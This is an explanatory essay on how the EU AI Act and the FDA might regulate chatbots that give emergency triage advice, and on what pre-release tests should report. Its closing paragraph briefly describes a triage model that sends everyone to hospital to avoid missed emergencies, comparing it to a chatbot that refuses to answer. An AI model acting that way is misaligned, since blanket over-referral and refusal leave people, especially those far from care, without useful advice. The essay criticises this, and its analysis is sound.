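In June 2026, four months after the ChatGPT Health study appeared, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising urgent cases, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty.

The evidence for the improvement comes from OpenAI's own physician-led evaluation, and no independent team appears to have repeated the original test on the updated product. The closest outside evidence is GPT-5.5's result on CARE-Bench, but that was a different test and possibly a different version of the model. Other researchers have access to the 60 original vignettes, so a retest would be easy. The retest should allow free conversation as well as lettered answers, because the answer format alone can change the measured miss rate severalfold.

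### The European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. EU legislators have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

Whether a product falls into this category depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A hospital tool that ranks arriving patients clearly qualifies, but a general chatbot probably does not, because its provider offers it for almost any task.

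A health product inside a chatbot is harder to classify. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But the Annex concerns triage, and a company can disclaim diagnosis while still telling users how soon to seek care. OpenAI also promotes its newer model as better at recognising urgent cases. However, the Annex lists triage systems in the same entry as emergency call handling and ambulance dispatch, which suggests that legislators had emergency services in mind rather than advice to people at home. The duties do not yet apply, so no regulator has had to enforce either reading.

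### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
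3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

Emergency triage software usually fails the fourth criterion. In guidance reissued on January 29, 2026, the FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and that people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure. Earlier guidance had also treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, and officials explain the change in an FDA briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) does not consider the revised guidance a fundamental move towards deregulation.

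The FDA's examples separate software roughly into diagnosis and triage. Software that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results can largely avoid device rules if the clinician reviews and finalises it, but software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre cannot. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary clinical data, but it does for one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Officials said at the briefing that a 24-hour prediction does not automatically fail the FDA's criteria, and that a language model can meet the fourth criterion if the professional can properly review the basis for its advice.

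Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third criterion, and the guidance states that it meets the definition of a device. This may have little practical effect, because the FDA also publishes a list of lower-risk software for which it does not intend to enforce device rules. The list includes tools that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. It also includes questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility, which is effectively triage.

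As a result, a stroke tool for trained staff, who can overrule it, is regulated as a device, while a questionnaire that tells a patient at home where to go may not be. The list seems to date from before modern chatbots, and the FDA may have judged simple checklists predictable enough. It is unclear whether an open conversation with a language model counts as a "questionnaire".

In the United States, a disclaimer does not settle whether a product is a medical device either, because FDA regulations let the agency infer intended use from the product's design and marketing. The agency has not yet specified when a general chatbot counts as a medical device. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in a regulated way.

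### The FDA's discussion paper

In August, the FDA sought public comments through *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how strongly the software steers what people do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), this scale runs from general information, through information that directs an action, to software that acts by itself. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling someone with chest pain to wait until tomorrow directs an action and could kill them, so triage advice would rank at least in the middle of the first scale and high on the second.

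The paper also suggests assessing software somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, using an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). This could work for triage if the test resembled the actual task, but in the British trial, the models' high exam scores did not predict how well members of the public did when using them.

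Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. It also points to the question of whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. For triage, this would be risky unless the monitoring included people who followed advice to stay at home.

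### What a pre-release test would have to report

A developer should test the complete product, including its hidden instructions, danger-sign rules and banners, because a result for the underlying model may not apply to it. The test report should give the version and date, and the developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Many products run on a model that another company owns and can update. Covington reports that the FDA wants the maker of the finished device to evaluate it and has asked how makers can detect such updates.

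The report should give the false-alarm rate and separate sensitivity figures for patients who need emergency care now and those who need care the same day. It should list results by illness, so that good scores on stroke and meningitis don't hide failures on asthma, and state how many independent cases each figure is based on. The table shows how many emergency cases a developer would need to test to establish, with 95% confidence, that a product misses fewer than 5% of emergencies.

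| Emergencies missed in the test | Independent emergencies needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The maternal assistant's test included 45 immediate emergencies, too few to meet this standard even with a perfect score. Meeting it for each of 20 dangerous illnesses would take at least 1,180 cases. That is a lot of work for physicians, but a large developer could easily afford it.

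The test cases should include incomplete messages, falsely reassuring remarks and early stages of illness, and evaluators should let the chatbot ask questions before they score its advice. They should run each case several times and report both the average and the share of emergencies that the chatbot caught every time. They should also report who set the correct answers, how often those people disagreed, and how many needless referrals the developer accepts for each extra emergency caught.

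*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices, on the grounds that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is a good reason to make developers pay for testing, but a weaker reason to let them choose the test cases, since a developer could tune its product to a test it had written.

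### The objection from access

Strict requirements could keep a useful tool from people who have nothing better. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. Its members include companies that would have to follow the rules, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A fair evaluation would compare an assistant with what the patient would otherwise use. For a pregnant woman several hours from a clinic, an assistant that catches most emergencies may be far better than a search engine or a neighbour's advice.

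Her isolation also makes both kinds of error worse. A false alarm may lead her to spend a day travelling and money she needs for something else. If the assistant misses an emergency, no nurse is nearby to notice. Poor access to care is therefore a reason to test a tool on the people who will depend on it, in their own languages.

The strength of the objection depends on what regulators require. Measuring rare misses precisely would mean following hundreds of thousands of users, and doing that before release could delay a helpful product for years. A test on written cases would not cause such a long delay. The ChatGPT Health team collected all its main answers by hand in three days, although writing the cases and agreeing on the correct answers took additional work. A regulator could require a published test of this kind before release and a study of real users afterwards.

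Testing models only on how many emergencies they miss would be a mistake, because the easiest way to pass is to send everyone to hospital. People who live near a hospital would lose some time and money. For people who cannot easily reach one, getting the same advice whatever their symptoms would be no more useful than a chatbot that refuses to answer.
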